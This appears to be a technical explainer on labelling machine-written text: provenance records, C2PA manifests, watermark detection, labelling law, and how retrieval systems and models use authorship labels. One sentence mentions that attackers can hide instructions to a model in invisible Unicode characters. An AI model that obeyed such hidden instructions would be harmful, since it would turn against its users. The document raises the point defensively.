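The writer field needs to include the model's version because models behave differently after an update. The field also lets an assistant recognise its own earlier answers. The date makes it possible to find pages written before their source was corrected.

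The most useful part of the label is its list of inputs, which lets an auditor trace both texts to one test report and count one series of trials rather than two. If someone deletes the overview, these lists also show which later pages drew on it, so nobody has to search the whole wiki for them. The identifiers must point to fixed versions. If the label named only "the pump test report" and the engineer later revised that report, a reader could not tell which figures the model had been given.

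An input list covers everything in the prompt, including documents that had no effect on the answer, but omits what the model took from its training. The information architect Talisman points out in the essay *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays* that retrieval records where a model looked, not where its understanding came from. If the overview had blamed "thickened lubricant", a claim in none of the inputs, the label would not explain where the idea came from, but it would let a reader check the inputs and find that none of them supports it.

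Software can count a text's rewrites by adding one to the highest count among its inputs. The test report has a count of 0, so the overview gets 1 and the answer drawn from it gets 2. Rewrites by people should count too, since a person can also leave out a temperature. A text that a model wrote from memory has no inputs, so its count should be "unknown", because 0 would make it look like an original observation. *Circular Knowledge Corruption*, a page of personal notes on LLM wikis, recommends a similar count and suggests flagging facts that rest only on other machine-written pages.

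The count is crude because it describes a whole document, not each claim in it. If the assistant had read the test report as well as the overview, its answer would still get a 2, even for figures it took straight from the report. A separate count for each sentence would be more exact, but the system would have to track which input each sentence came from.

Only the last field, which names whoever checked the text, needs a person. The manager's name does not belong there, because saving a page is not the same as checking it. The engineer's name would belong there if she had compared the overview with her report, and the label should also state what she compared it with. An empty field is useful too, because it stops readers from assuming that someone checked the text.

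### Writing the label in a standard form

A general format for describing where things come from already exists, so a company does not need to invent its own. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it as *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

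For the overview, the main statements would look like this, with shortened names:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(summarising, report_v2) | The summarising activity used version 2 of the test report |
| wasGeneratedBy(overview, summarising, 2026-04-14T09:12:00) | It produced the overview at that time |
| wasDerivedFrom(overview, report_v2) | The overview draws on the report |
| wasAssociatedWith(summarising, assistant_4.2) | Assistant 4.2 did the summarising |
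| actedOnBehalfOf(assistant_4.2, manager) | It did so for the manager |

The first and third statements make different claims. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used that paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a retrieval system may place ten passages in a prompt and get an answer that reflects only two. The system can record with certainty which passages it used, but it usually has to estimate from the model's citations which ones the answer derives from.

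PROV also has a statement for recording that an entity no longer exists. After someone deletes the overview, the wiki can keep its identifier, its inputs and the date of deletion. The link in the purchasing memo then leads to this record, and readers can still trace the memo back to the test report.

If this chain is complete, the number of rewrites doesn't need to be recorded separately, because software can follow the derivations back and count them. Checking is harder to record. A company can describe a check as another activity, in which the engineer used both the overview and the report, but *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent prompts, corrections or human validation. The company would have to define its own terms for these, as PROV allows. PROV can also record that one document came from another, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026)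 notes that it has no built-in way to record that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. The overview could therefore misreport the trials even if its PROV record were flawless.

### Missing and false labels

Most machine-written pages on the web today have no label. An assistant's maker can add labels automatically, but they can be lost when software copies or converts a document, and a manager can still paste in an unlabelled paragraph from another company's chatbot. A missing label is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text. Detectors remain useful for unlabelled text, and a store that uses both can treat a label as a record of the text's origin and a detector's result as a guess.

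People can also lie in labels. A content farm might claim that a doctor wrote its health pages, or list respectable sources that its model never used. Digital signatures help with part of this. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard for signed records that makes later tampering evident. However, a signature only ties a statement to whoever signed it and doesn't show that the statement is true.

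How far to trust a label then depends on who vouches for it. PROV lets users treat a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own author and date, so a reader can see whether the firm's document system or an unknown website made the label. Archivists have long worked this way. Talisman cites Hilary Jenkinson, whose 1922 manual asked archives to maintain an unbroken line of responsible custodians for each record. A company that runs both the assistant and the wiki can come close to that standard, but the open web cannot, so labels there deserve less trust.

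A label marking a page as machine-written is fairly credible even without a signature, because few publishers gain by passing off a person's work as a machine's. A claim of human authorship needs more support, since publishers more often gain by making it falsely.

### Mixed text and the link to reliability

A yes-or-no label also fails for text that people and models wrote together. An engineer may draft a report, have a model polish it and then correct the result. Researchers don't agree on what to call such a document. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in the most lightly edited version of one of their datasets the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of editing. As more people write with AI tools, "AI was involved" may become true of nearly every page and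 no longer help readers tell them apart.

A record of steps avoids the problem of where to draw the line. It can show that the engineer supplied the figures, that Assistant 4.2 revised the wording and that the engineer checked the final version. Karr and colleagues recommend much the same evidence to universities, advising them to look at drafts, revision histories and disclosed AI use rather than detector scores alone. Recording steps makes the record longer, and logging every corrected comma would bury the useful entries. A sensible compromise is to log a model's edits only when they go beyond spelling and punctuation.

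The remaining objection is that machine authorship is a poor guide to reliability, and there is good evidence for it. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the synthetic pages contained the right answer more often than the web pages they came from, and the distorted citations Greenberg studied were all made by people. In Huang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the first batch of machine-written passages slightly improved the search. The share of questions with the right answer somewhere in the top five passages rose from 65.6% to 67.1%, although the models' own answers became a little worse. The team suggests that future systems could check machine-written passages and keep the correct ones.

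The same experiment also shows that the way a model produces a text matters. In separate runs without a detector, the team added only one kind of machine-written passage at a time. Averaged over the four question sets, the share of correct answers fell from 64.4% to 58.4% by round 10 when the models wrote from memory, but only to 62.1% when they reworded existing passages. Reworded passages may have done less harm partly because they were not aimed at the question and so displaced fewer human ones. Still, the inputs field would distinguish the two kinds, which a plain "AI-generated" label would not.

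A store's owner who deleted everything labelled as machine-written would lose good evidence. For example, a summary that keeps the pump's figures and that the engineer has checked is better evidence than a colleague's hazy memory of the trials.

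## Where labels are lost between writing and retrieval

Suppose the firm's assistant writes a full label for the quarterly overview in April, listing its own version number, the date, the documents it read and the fact that nobody has checked the result. That label can help the buyer in September only if it still comes with the passage that the search returns. Before then, people and software may copy, convert, split, index, summarise or translate the page. Most of these steps keep the words and drop everything around them, so whether the label survives depends largely on where the assistant put it.

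### Five places to put a label

A visible notice is a line in the text itself, such as "AI summary, not checked". File metadata are properties that a Word or PDF file stores alongside its text, such as the author and creation date. Anyone who can edit the file can change these properties.

A signed manifest is metadata protected against tampering. The leading standard is *Content Credentials*, a specification from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In this standard, a manifest starts with statements about a file, for example that a certain model produced it. Software packs these statements into a claim and digitally signs it. The manifest normally also holds a hash, a short code computed from the file's content, which lets a reader's software check whether the content has changed since the signing.

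A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which a detector can test for later. A label can also be stored in the knowledge store's own database, in a field next to the text.

In ordinary office and search software, each of these usually fares as follows:

| Step | Visible notice | File metadata | Signed manifest | Watermark | Database field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste one paragraph | Lost unless it is in that paragraph | Lost | Usually lost | Survives, but harder to detect | Lost |
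| Convert to plain text | Survives | Lost unless software copies it | Lost, except in C2PA's plain-text form | Survives | Survives if the new record keeps it |
| Cut into chunks | In one chunk only | Lost unless software copies it | No longer matches the text | Harder to detect in each chunk | Survives if software copies it to every chunk |
| Index and search | Stays in its chunk | Lost unless a database field holds it | Nobody checks it by default | Stays in the words | Survives if the search returns it |
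| Summarise | Often lost | Lost unless software copies it | No longer matches the text | Often lost | Lost unless software copies it |
| Translate | Usually survives | Lost unless software copies it | No longer matches the text | Mostly lost | Lost unless software copies it |

A database field can hold the whole label, but the label is lost wherever nobody has set up software to copy that field. The watermark lasts through the most steps without such software, though it holds the least information.

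### Signed labels in plain text

Manifests are hard to store in text because a plain text file contains only characters. C2PA has three ways to embed them, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page of a software library that supports all three. In a web page, the manifest goes into the HTML code. In a structured text file, it goes into a comment or the block of settings at the top. In text with no structure, the software encodes the manifest as invisible characters.

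The second method suits a wiki written in Markdown, a simple text format that many LLM wikis use. Docs.rs' *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, the documentation of another library, shows the manifest between two marker lines, either in a comment or in the settings block. The manifest then stays with the file through copying and backups. But when ingestion software splits the file into chunks, the manifest ends up in only one of them or disappears with the other settings.

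The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display, such as a coloured or a plain emoji. Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has 256 of them, enough to represent each byte of the manifest with one character. A manifest of 5,000 bytes adds 5,000 characters to the text. The library's makers say these persist through copying and pasting, which is true only if the copied passage includes the whole block. A tool that cuts text every 1,000 characters would split this manifest into at least five pieces, and software could not verify any of them.

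The Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text* objects that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules. Companies may also want to delete these characters because attackers can use them to hide instructions to a model in a harmless-looking page. Routine cleaning may therefore remove a label in this form.

A company can avoid these problems by storing the manifest elsewhere. C2PA's guidance describes external repositories for formats that do not support embedding, such as text. The wiki page then needs only an identifier that leads to the manifest, but an identifier in the page's text can be lost in the same ways as a visible notice.

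### The watermark test

A word-choice watermark needs no extra characters. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In the common version of this watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a set of tokens before each choice, then raises their probabilities. The set changes from one position to the next, so a reader sees no repeated words or odd phrases.

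A detector with the same key can reconstruct the favoured sets and count how often the text used them. If the sets contain a share γ of all tokens, then about γT of the T tokens in an unmarked text will be favoured by chance. The test measures how far the actual number g exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so a z of 4 means that the number of favoured tokens in the text is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

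*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a γ of 0.25 and a boost that makes each favoured token about 4.5 times as likely relative to the others. With that boost, at most about 60% of tokens will be favoured on average. The share is lower where the model has little choice of wording, as in "−10 °C" or the name of a pump. The table assumes the same γ and three possible shares:

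| Favoured share | z in 200 tokens | z in a 50-token chunk | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.2 | 4.1 | 48 |
| 35% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 300 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1,200 |

A watermark is easy to detect even in a short chunk when 50% of the tokens match it. If rewriting cuts that share to 35%, a 200-token passage still gives fairly strong evidence, but a 50-token chunk gives almost none, because about one human-written chunk in 20 would match its score of 1.6 or exceed it by chance. A threshold low enough to catch half of the rewritten chunks would wrongly flag about 5,000 of every 100,000 human-written ones.

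The test is also slightly less reliable on short chunks than the z-score implies, because the count of favoured tokens in a short text does not quite follow a normal curve. A normal curve puts the chance of a z of 4.1 or more at about 1 in 44,000, but the exact chance that 25 or more of 50 tokens are favoured is about 1 in 8,000.

Software can avoid part of this problem by running the test before it cuts up the document, then storing the result with every chunk. But testing the whole document can give a weaker result when only part of it is watermarked. If the manager pastes 200 watermarked tokens into a page with 800 human-written ones, the passage alone scores 8.2, but the whole page has only 30% favoured tokens and scores 3.7. It is safer to test both the whole page and overlapping passages within it, and to raise the threshold to allow for the extra tests.

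### How well watermarks survive rewriting

Summarising replaces many of a text's words, whereas cutting leaves the remaining words intact. A replacement word may not be in the favoured set, and it can also change which set the detector reconstructs for the next position.

*WeaveMark* (2026) compared how different edits damage watermarks that carry a 16-bit message. In texts of 200 tokens, summarising and translating into another language and back did far more damage than cutting or copying and pasting. Round-trip translation was the hardest test for every method. After it, WeaveMark's method recovered the message 36.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best rival. Reading a whole message is harder than detecting a watermark, so a text might still be recognisable as machine-written even if its message is unreadable.

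Translating a summary into another language probably removes more of a word-choice watermark than translating it there and back, because the return translation restores many of the original words. A Thai version of an English summary contains hardly any of those words, so a detector might have to translate the text back into English before it could find any watermark.

Rewriting also weakened watermarks in other tests, though by different amounts. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-mini paraphrased marked texts, and GPT-5-nano translated others into Chinese and back. Both made the watermark harder to detect, but the signal was stronger in longer texts. *PASA* (2026) found that paraphrasing sharply weakened watermarks based on exact tokens but had less effect on the paper's own method, which ties the pattern to meaning.

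Sturdier marks can lead a detector to mistake human writing for marked text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity as it writes and later looks for traces of that change in the text. Detection of text the model had written freely stayed largely stable after paraphrasing. But paraphrasing human-written text made the detector slightly less accurate overall, because some of that text then resembled marked text. The detector could therefore produce false matches in a store of human notes that staff have polished with AI tools.

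These papers all compare their own new methods with older ones, so their authors have a reason to choose tests that favor the new methods. The tests also used mostly small open models. The results support the general pattern in the table, but they do not show how often the marks survive in commercial assistants.

A 16-bit message is too short to list the inputs, but it could hold a record number from the company's database. If a pasted paragraph kept its watermark, software could read the number and retrieve the full label. Sixteen bits can number only 65,536 documents, so a company with more would need a longer message, which is harder to recover from a short text.

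### Inside one organisation

A company that runs both the assistant and the wiki can do most of this labeling without a watermark. It can give every page an identifier, store the label in a database field, and attach either a copy of the label or a pointer to it to each chunk. Pointers are easier to correct. If the overview is cut into 40 chunks and the engineer later checks it, only one record has to change instead of 40.

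According to their 2025 documentation, LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits for building RAG systems, both copied a document's metadata to its chunks by default. However, LangChain did so only if the developer passed it a document object. If the developer passed it a string of text, it returned strings without metadata.

The metadata depend on how the file is loaded. LangChain's PDF loader could record properties such as the author and creation date, but its plain-text loader recorded little beyond the file's location. Neither checked C2PA signatures. A developer who wants the label in the database therefore has to read it from the original file and store it in a metadata field before splitting the text.

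In the same period, the embedding database Chroma returned metadata with its search results by default, while its competitor Pinecone returned only identifiers and scores unless the query asked for more.

Labels can also be lost at the last step, when search results are put into the prompt. LangChain's standard method for doing this used only the documents' text, while LlamaIndex included the metadata unless the developer excluded it. A company can therefore label every chunk correctly and still send the model none of the labels. These defaults change between versions, so the company should test its own system by saving a labelled page, searching for it and reading the prompt that reaches the model.

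Staff will still paste in paragraphs from elsewhere. To identify text from the company's own assistant, the wiki could compare each new page with a log of the assistant's answers. If it found an exact match, it could restore the label that was lost when only the text was copied. This check would miss answers from other companies' chatbots and answers that staff had reworded.

### On the open web

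No single party controls the whole path from writing to retrieval on the web. A model's maker may add a label, but an author then pastes the text into a publishing system, a host serves the page, a crawler extracts the text and a search index splits it up. Any of these steps can accidentally remove the label. Common Crawl, for example, offers its archived pages both as original HTML and as extracted plain text, and a manifest stored in the HTML is missing from the plain text.

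A watermark can survive all of this, but a reader needs the right detector to find it. Text from an unknown model may need a separate test for each company whose model could have written it, and every extra test adds a chance of a false match. The companies also keep their detection keys secret, since anyone with a key can work out how to imitate the mark. Search engines would therefore depend on detectors that the model makers run or share.

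### Whether a summary should inherit the label

When a model summarises a labelled summary, the new text needs its own label, because a model wrote it too. It should also link to the earlier summary's label, so that readers can trace the new text back through that summary.

Labeling is hard when a person writes the new version. If the buyer reads the overview and writes a memo in her own words, calling the memo "AI-generated" would be false, but leaving out any mention of AI would hide a step in which the temperature threshold disappeared. Recording the writer and the inputs separately solves this, because the record can then show that the memo has a human writer and a machine-written input.

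A single inherited mark would soon appear on almost every page. Suppose 16% of existing pages are marked, and each new page draws on ten existing pages chosen at random. If one marked input is enough to pass on the mark, about 83% of the new pages will inherit it (1 − 0.84¹⁰). A list of inputs avoids this because it shows which sources each page used, so a reader can ignore those irrelevant to the claim in question.

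Translation and spellchecking are simpler because they are not meant to change the claims. The new version should keep the old label and add a line for the latest step. One reason to record the step is that a translator can still make mistakes.

The software around the model is the best place to add all this information, because it puts the chunks into the prompt and can copy their identifiers into the new label. Asking the model to list its sources is less reliable, because it may leave one out or name one it did not use. When a person writes the page, the wiki can list the documents that person had open and let them choose which ones to record.

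Published rules only partly address this loss of labels. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) promise their best efforts to keep existing metadata marks when marked content becomes an input to their systems. An assistant that summarises a marked Word file should therefore carry the mark into the new file where this is technically feasible. But in a typical RAG system, the input is a chunk of bare text, which may have already lost its mark.

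### What the law requires

Three sets of rules that apply in 2026 differ most in whether they cover text at all:

| Law | Does it cover text? | Who must act? | Does it reach storage and retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, with exceptions | Makers of AI systems, and some publishers | Platforms and search engines have no duty to keep marks |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | AI services, platforms and people who post content | Platforms must check content, but private stores have no such duty |
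| California AI Transparency Act | The marking duty covers only images, video and audio | Makers of large AI systems, and large platforms from 2027 | Platforms must not knowingly remove provenance data |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems new to the EU market have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gives older systems until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Text already in circulation before August needs no mark (Cobalt, 2026), so most of the text now in wikis and on the web will stay unmarked.

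The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list summaries among the changes that require a mark, along with paraphrases that alter style, structure and meaning. Translations are exempt, as are spelling and grammar corrections. If a tool translates a watermarked summary, the watermark will probably disappear, and on the Commission's reading the tool does not have to add a new one.

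Two other exceptions matter for knowledge stores. The first covers output that only machines exchange and process. An agent's notes to itself would probably fall under it if no person ever read them, even if the agent rewrote and reused them many times. The second covers certain business systems whose output is strictly technical, intended for a limited group of staff and protected against use outside the company. An in-house tool that writes pump summaries might qualify, but a chatbot that the public can also use would not.

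The guidelines are not binding, and courts may read the Act differently. According to the European Commission (2026) communication that accompanied them, they apply only after formal adoption, once every language version is ready.

For technical details, companies can follow the voluntary code of practice published in June 2026, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The 95 signatories of its section for AI makers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, which makes Grokipedia (European Commission, 2026).

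The code requires both signed metadata and a watermark for text inside files such as Word documents and PDFs. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's conditions for signed metadata. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only a watermark, on the assumption that such text "cannot transport metadata", although C2PA tries to make it do so with invisible characters. Web pages fit both definitions, because the code lists HTML as an example of a file and text shown on a website as an example of free-form text.

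Texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, need no watermark. Many answers that people paste into memos are shorter, such as "the pump is unreliable". The threshold applies to the text as the model writes it, so a longer answer gets a watermark even if a search system later cuts it into 50-token chunks.

A search operator may also be unable to read the watermarks. The code lets companies restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because detection in such text is less reliable. Its examples of experts include regulators, journalists and researchers, but not firms that want to scan their own indexes. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together, for instance through a public signal that shows which company's detector to use.

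Only companies that sign the code commit to preserving metadata marks on inputs, and the code and the guidelines only encourage platforms and search engines to keep marks after publication. Under the guidelines, AI makers need not keep a full record of where content came from. The code encourages signatories to record the system's name, its maker and the time, but does not call for a list of source documents.

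Article 50(4) separately requires organisations to include a visible notice disclosing the origin of machine-written text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news article that a model wrote and an editor approved can therefore appear without a notice, although the model's maker still has to mark the output.

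China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the steps between writing and retrieval. AI services must add a visible notice to or around generated text and put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. If a service lets users copy, download or export content, the resulting file must contain the visible notice. Users can ask for a version without the notice, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

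Platforms in China must also check the metadata of content that users post and add a notice if they find a hidden label. The EU encourages this but does not require it. The Chinese rules still concern distribution to the public and do not cover how a company splits up or searches its own documents. A label on the platform can therefore be lost when another service collects only the text.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay, includes text in its definition of a generative AI system but requires marking only for images, video and audio. From January 2027, amendments passed in 2025 will forbid large platforms, including search engines, from knowingly removing standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. That rule comes closer to governing retrieval than anything in the EU's AI Act, but California's act does not require AI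 makers to create such data for text.

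## How a retrieval system can use a label

Suppose the labels in the engineering firm's wiki have survived, and the buyer asks whether the pump is reliable. The search finds the test report and three machine-written summaries of it. The scores are invented:

| Document | Content on the pump | Label | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly overview | "The pump fails in the cold" | Written from the test report, unchecked | 0.82 |
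| Assistant's answer in the purchasing memo | "The pump is unreliable" | Written from the overview, unchecked | 0.80 |
| Support FAQ | "38 of 40 trials succeeded; both failures were below −10 °C" | Written from the test report, checked by the engineer | 0.79 |
| Test report | Tables of results from 40 trials | The engineer's own observations | 0.70 |

If the system passes only the top three results to the model, the model never sees the report.

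### Five uses on one question

The system could exclude machine-written documents, rank them lower, replace them with their root source, group documents that share a root source, or show the labels to the answering model:

| Use of the label | What the model receives | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overview, memo, FAQ | The pump is unreliable, especially in the cold |
| Exclude | Test report | 2 of 40 trials failed, both below −10 °C |
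| Rank lower (score × 0.8) | Test report, overview, memo | The right figures, perhaps with "unreliable" added |
| Fetch the root source | Test report | 2 of 40 trials failed, both below −10 °C |
| Group by root source | One entry for the trials, plus room for two other sources | Depends on which text represents the group |
| Show the label | Overview, memo, FAQ, each with its label | Depends on how the model weighs the labels |

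Excluding summaries and fetching their source give the same answer here only because the search found the report. Suppose the report had ranked 200th and the system considered only the first 100 candidates. If the system excluded the summaries, the model would get nothing about the pump. If it instead used the summaries' lists of inputs to fetch their source, the model would get the report without reading the summaries.

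A root source can also be wrong. If the engineer discovered that her thermometer had been faulty and corrected only the FAQ, fetching the report would bring back the old temperatures. It is safer to give the model both the report and any summary that a person has checked. The overview's inputs include every test report from the quarter, so the software would have to search those reports for passages about the pump instead of putting them all in the prompt.

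Using the label in ranking requires a multiplier that is hard to choose. If the system multiplies the summaries' scores by 0.9, they fall to between 0.71 and 0.74, and the report still comes last. At 0.8, the report comes first, but a mechanic's note about repairs that scored 0.66 would outrank the FAQ, which answers the question much better.

Grouping stops the system from counting the same evidence more than once, but it may not restore details that a summary left out. If the highest-scoring document represents the group, the model may read "The pump fails in the cold" only once, but the temperature is still missing. Groups can also grow too large. Suppose an annual review draws on every test report the firm filed that year, and the software groups any documents that share an input. All the year's trials, of every product, would then count as one piece of evidence. The system can avoid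 this by counting root sources separately for each claim, which requires a list of inputs for each sentence.

### How models react to "machine-written"

Showing the label leaves the decision to the answering model. Researchers have tested this directly, though with older models. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave three models questions with ten search results each, only one of which contained the answer. They marked every document as written by a human or an LLM, and in some runs they swapped the labels. The table shows how often each model cited the relevant document when a person had written it and Llama 3 had reworded the other nine:

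| Model | No labels | Relevant document labelled human | Relevant document labelled LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 72.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 77.8% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 77.8% | 70.2% |

Each model's share of correct answers varied by less than three percentage points across the three conditions.

The same happened when the relevant document was a machine rewrite. GPT-4 cited it 64.6% of the time when it was correctly labeled as machine-written and 72.2% of the time when it was falsely labeled as human-written. The rewrites were meant to keep the content of the originals, so the label didn't indicate their quality. A "machine-written" label with no other information therefore seems to make a model slightly less likely to cite a summary, whether the summary is good or bad. In the wiki, it would count against the checked FAQ as much as against the overview.

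A model might change only its citations, repeating the overview's claim while linking to the test report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a related failure, in which a model checks a suggested answer and explicitly rejects it, but the suggestion still determines its final answer. Excluding or replacing a document avoids this risk because the faulty text never enters the prompt.

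Newer models also react to authorship labels, but the effects are small on average and uneven. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identical texts under different filenames and asked them to rate the writing out of 10. For 90 machine-written texts, scores were 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI model than when it named a person. For four texts Popov wrote himself, the AI names lowered the average scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini but raised those from Claude.

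Labels shifted the scores of some individual texts by more than the average. Compared with a neutral filename, a rival model's name raised Claude's score for an article on junior chess by 0.77 points and lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. An operator therefore cannot cancel the bias with a fixed correction. These scores also rated writing quality, which differs from a text's weight as evidence. In a test closer to factual judgement, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attributing a statement to an LLM changed several models' agreement with it by less than one percentage point.

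Naming the model that wrote a text can introduce a further bias. Gemini scored its own texts 0.16 points higher when the filename named Gemini than when it named a rival. The software could use the model's name for its own checks and leave it out of the prompt.

### Telling a model what a document rests on

A model has better reason to discount a document because of the inputs it was made from than because of who wrote it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. In one comparison, two speakers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. This difference alone shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 59 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. Repeating a single report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and having a second speaker repeat it shifted them by 6.

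Models can therefore respond strongly when a prompt makes clear that two reports share a source, but they do not do so reliably. When the evidence was arranged differently, the same information shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.

The study also tested whether models that recognise a reliable source rely on it. It gave them two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped these track records. Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol each identified the more reliable source at least 99% of the time, but the swap shifted their choices by 0, 6 and 100 percentage points respectively. If a company's assistant correctly identifies the more reliable document, that does not show it will use that document.

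Other tests also give mixed results. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. But they were especially likely to accept text presented as the official result of a lookup tool, which is how search results often reach an assistant. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

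Better instructions can make labels more effective. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tried several additions to the prompt on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging those facts as a structured record made no clear difference. Adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. A smaller Qwen model still ignored the records, although the rule made it more sensitive to shared sources.

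For the pump, the system could follow the search results with the sentence "Documents 1, 2 and 3 are all based on the same 40 trials, so count them as one source". With only a general request to consider credibility, the model would have to work out the overlap itself.

Repetition can still overpower a source label. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. When each version appeared once, the models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against a repeated table from social media:

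| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, under two users' names | 34 points | Social media |
| Two copies, under one user's name | 30 points | Social media |
| One copy, with both users' names above it | 6 points | Government |

Repetition of the text evidently mattered more than the number of people behind it. A system that groups documents should therefore print the text of only one document per group and list the others by title. If it prints all four pump documents under a shared heading, the repetition may still sway the model.

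Telling the models that repetition should not influence them weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. Training is more promising. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, who trained models to consider credibility when writing an answer. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The study's models had to choose an answer without step-by-step reasoning, so repetition may affect current assistants less.

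### Why origin alone is a poor filter

Some evidence supports excluding machine-written text. In Huang, Zhu and colleagues' simulation, answers after ten rounds were more accurate with the best detector than without one.

But machine-written text can also improve a store. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, added it to a collection of Wikipedia passages on purpose. For each of 3,610 questions, they looked for passages that contained the right answer but ranked between 6th and 1,000th in a word-matching search. A model then reworded one of these passages or summarised several to suit the question. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered the questions from the top five results:

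| Material available to the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 33.5% | 41.9% |
| Original collection | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Collection with added machine-written passages | 50.3–57.3% | 46.9–49.3% |

Filtering by origin would have removed every added passage and, with them, the whole gain. The gain is larger than an operator could expect, because the researchers used the known answers to choose most of the source passages. Still, the test shows how machine-written text can help a system find evidence it would otherwise miss. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 45.9% to at least 59.8%. A system that fetches root sources could use such passages to find the originals and then give the originals to the model.

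The two experiments probably disagree because their models worked from different inputs. Huang, Zhu and colleagues' models wrote some passages from memory or earlier machine text, while Zur and colleagues mostly supplied theirs with passages known to contain the answer. In a separate test, Zur and colleagues measured the share of sentences in a machine-written text that were supported by at least one relevant document. The share was 62% when GPT-4 wrote from memory and 97% when it reworded a relevant document, compared with 39% and 91% for Llama 3. The reworded texts had an advantage because they were checked against documents that included their own source. A retrieval system that reads a summary's list of inputs would have the same advantage when checking it.

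In Druck and Smith's regression, a page's citation rate rose when the assistant citing it had written it, but not just because a machine had. This suggests a narrower filter, in which an assistant skips its own earlier answers and any text whose inputs lead back to them but still uses other summaries. The filter would remove the answer in the purchasing memo but keep the FAQ. It would also keep the overview, so it might slow the loss of variety without restoring the missing temperature.

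Druck and Smith list filters and more varied search results among the possible remedies, but they tested neither. They also warn that similar results sometimes reflect a real consensus, which a system that forces variety could hide.

### Missing labels, human write-ups and cost

If a store labels only some of its machine-written text, readers may assume a person wrote the rest and trust it more than they should. Several studies have found that readers favour text they believe a person wrote. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, people chose the machine-written text 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and LLM judges trusted identical content more when it was labelled as human-written.

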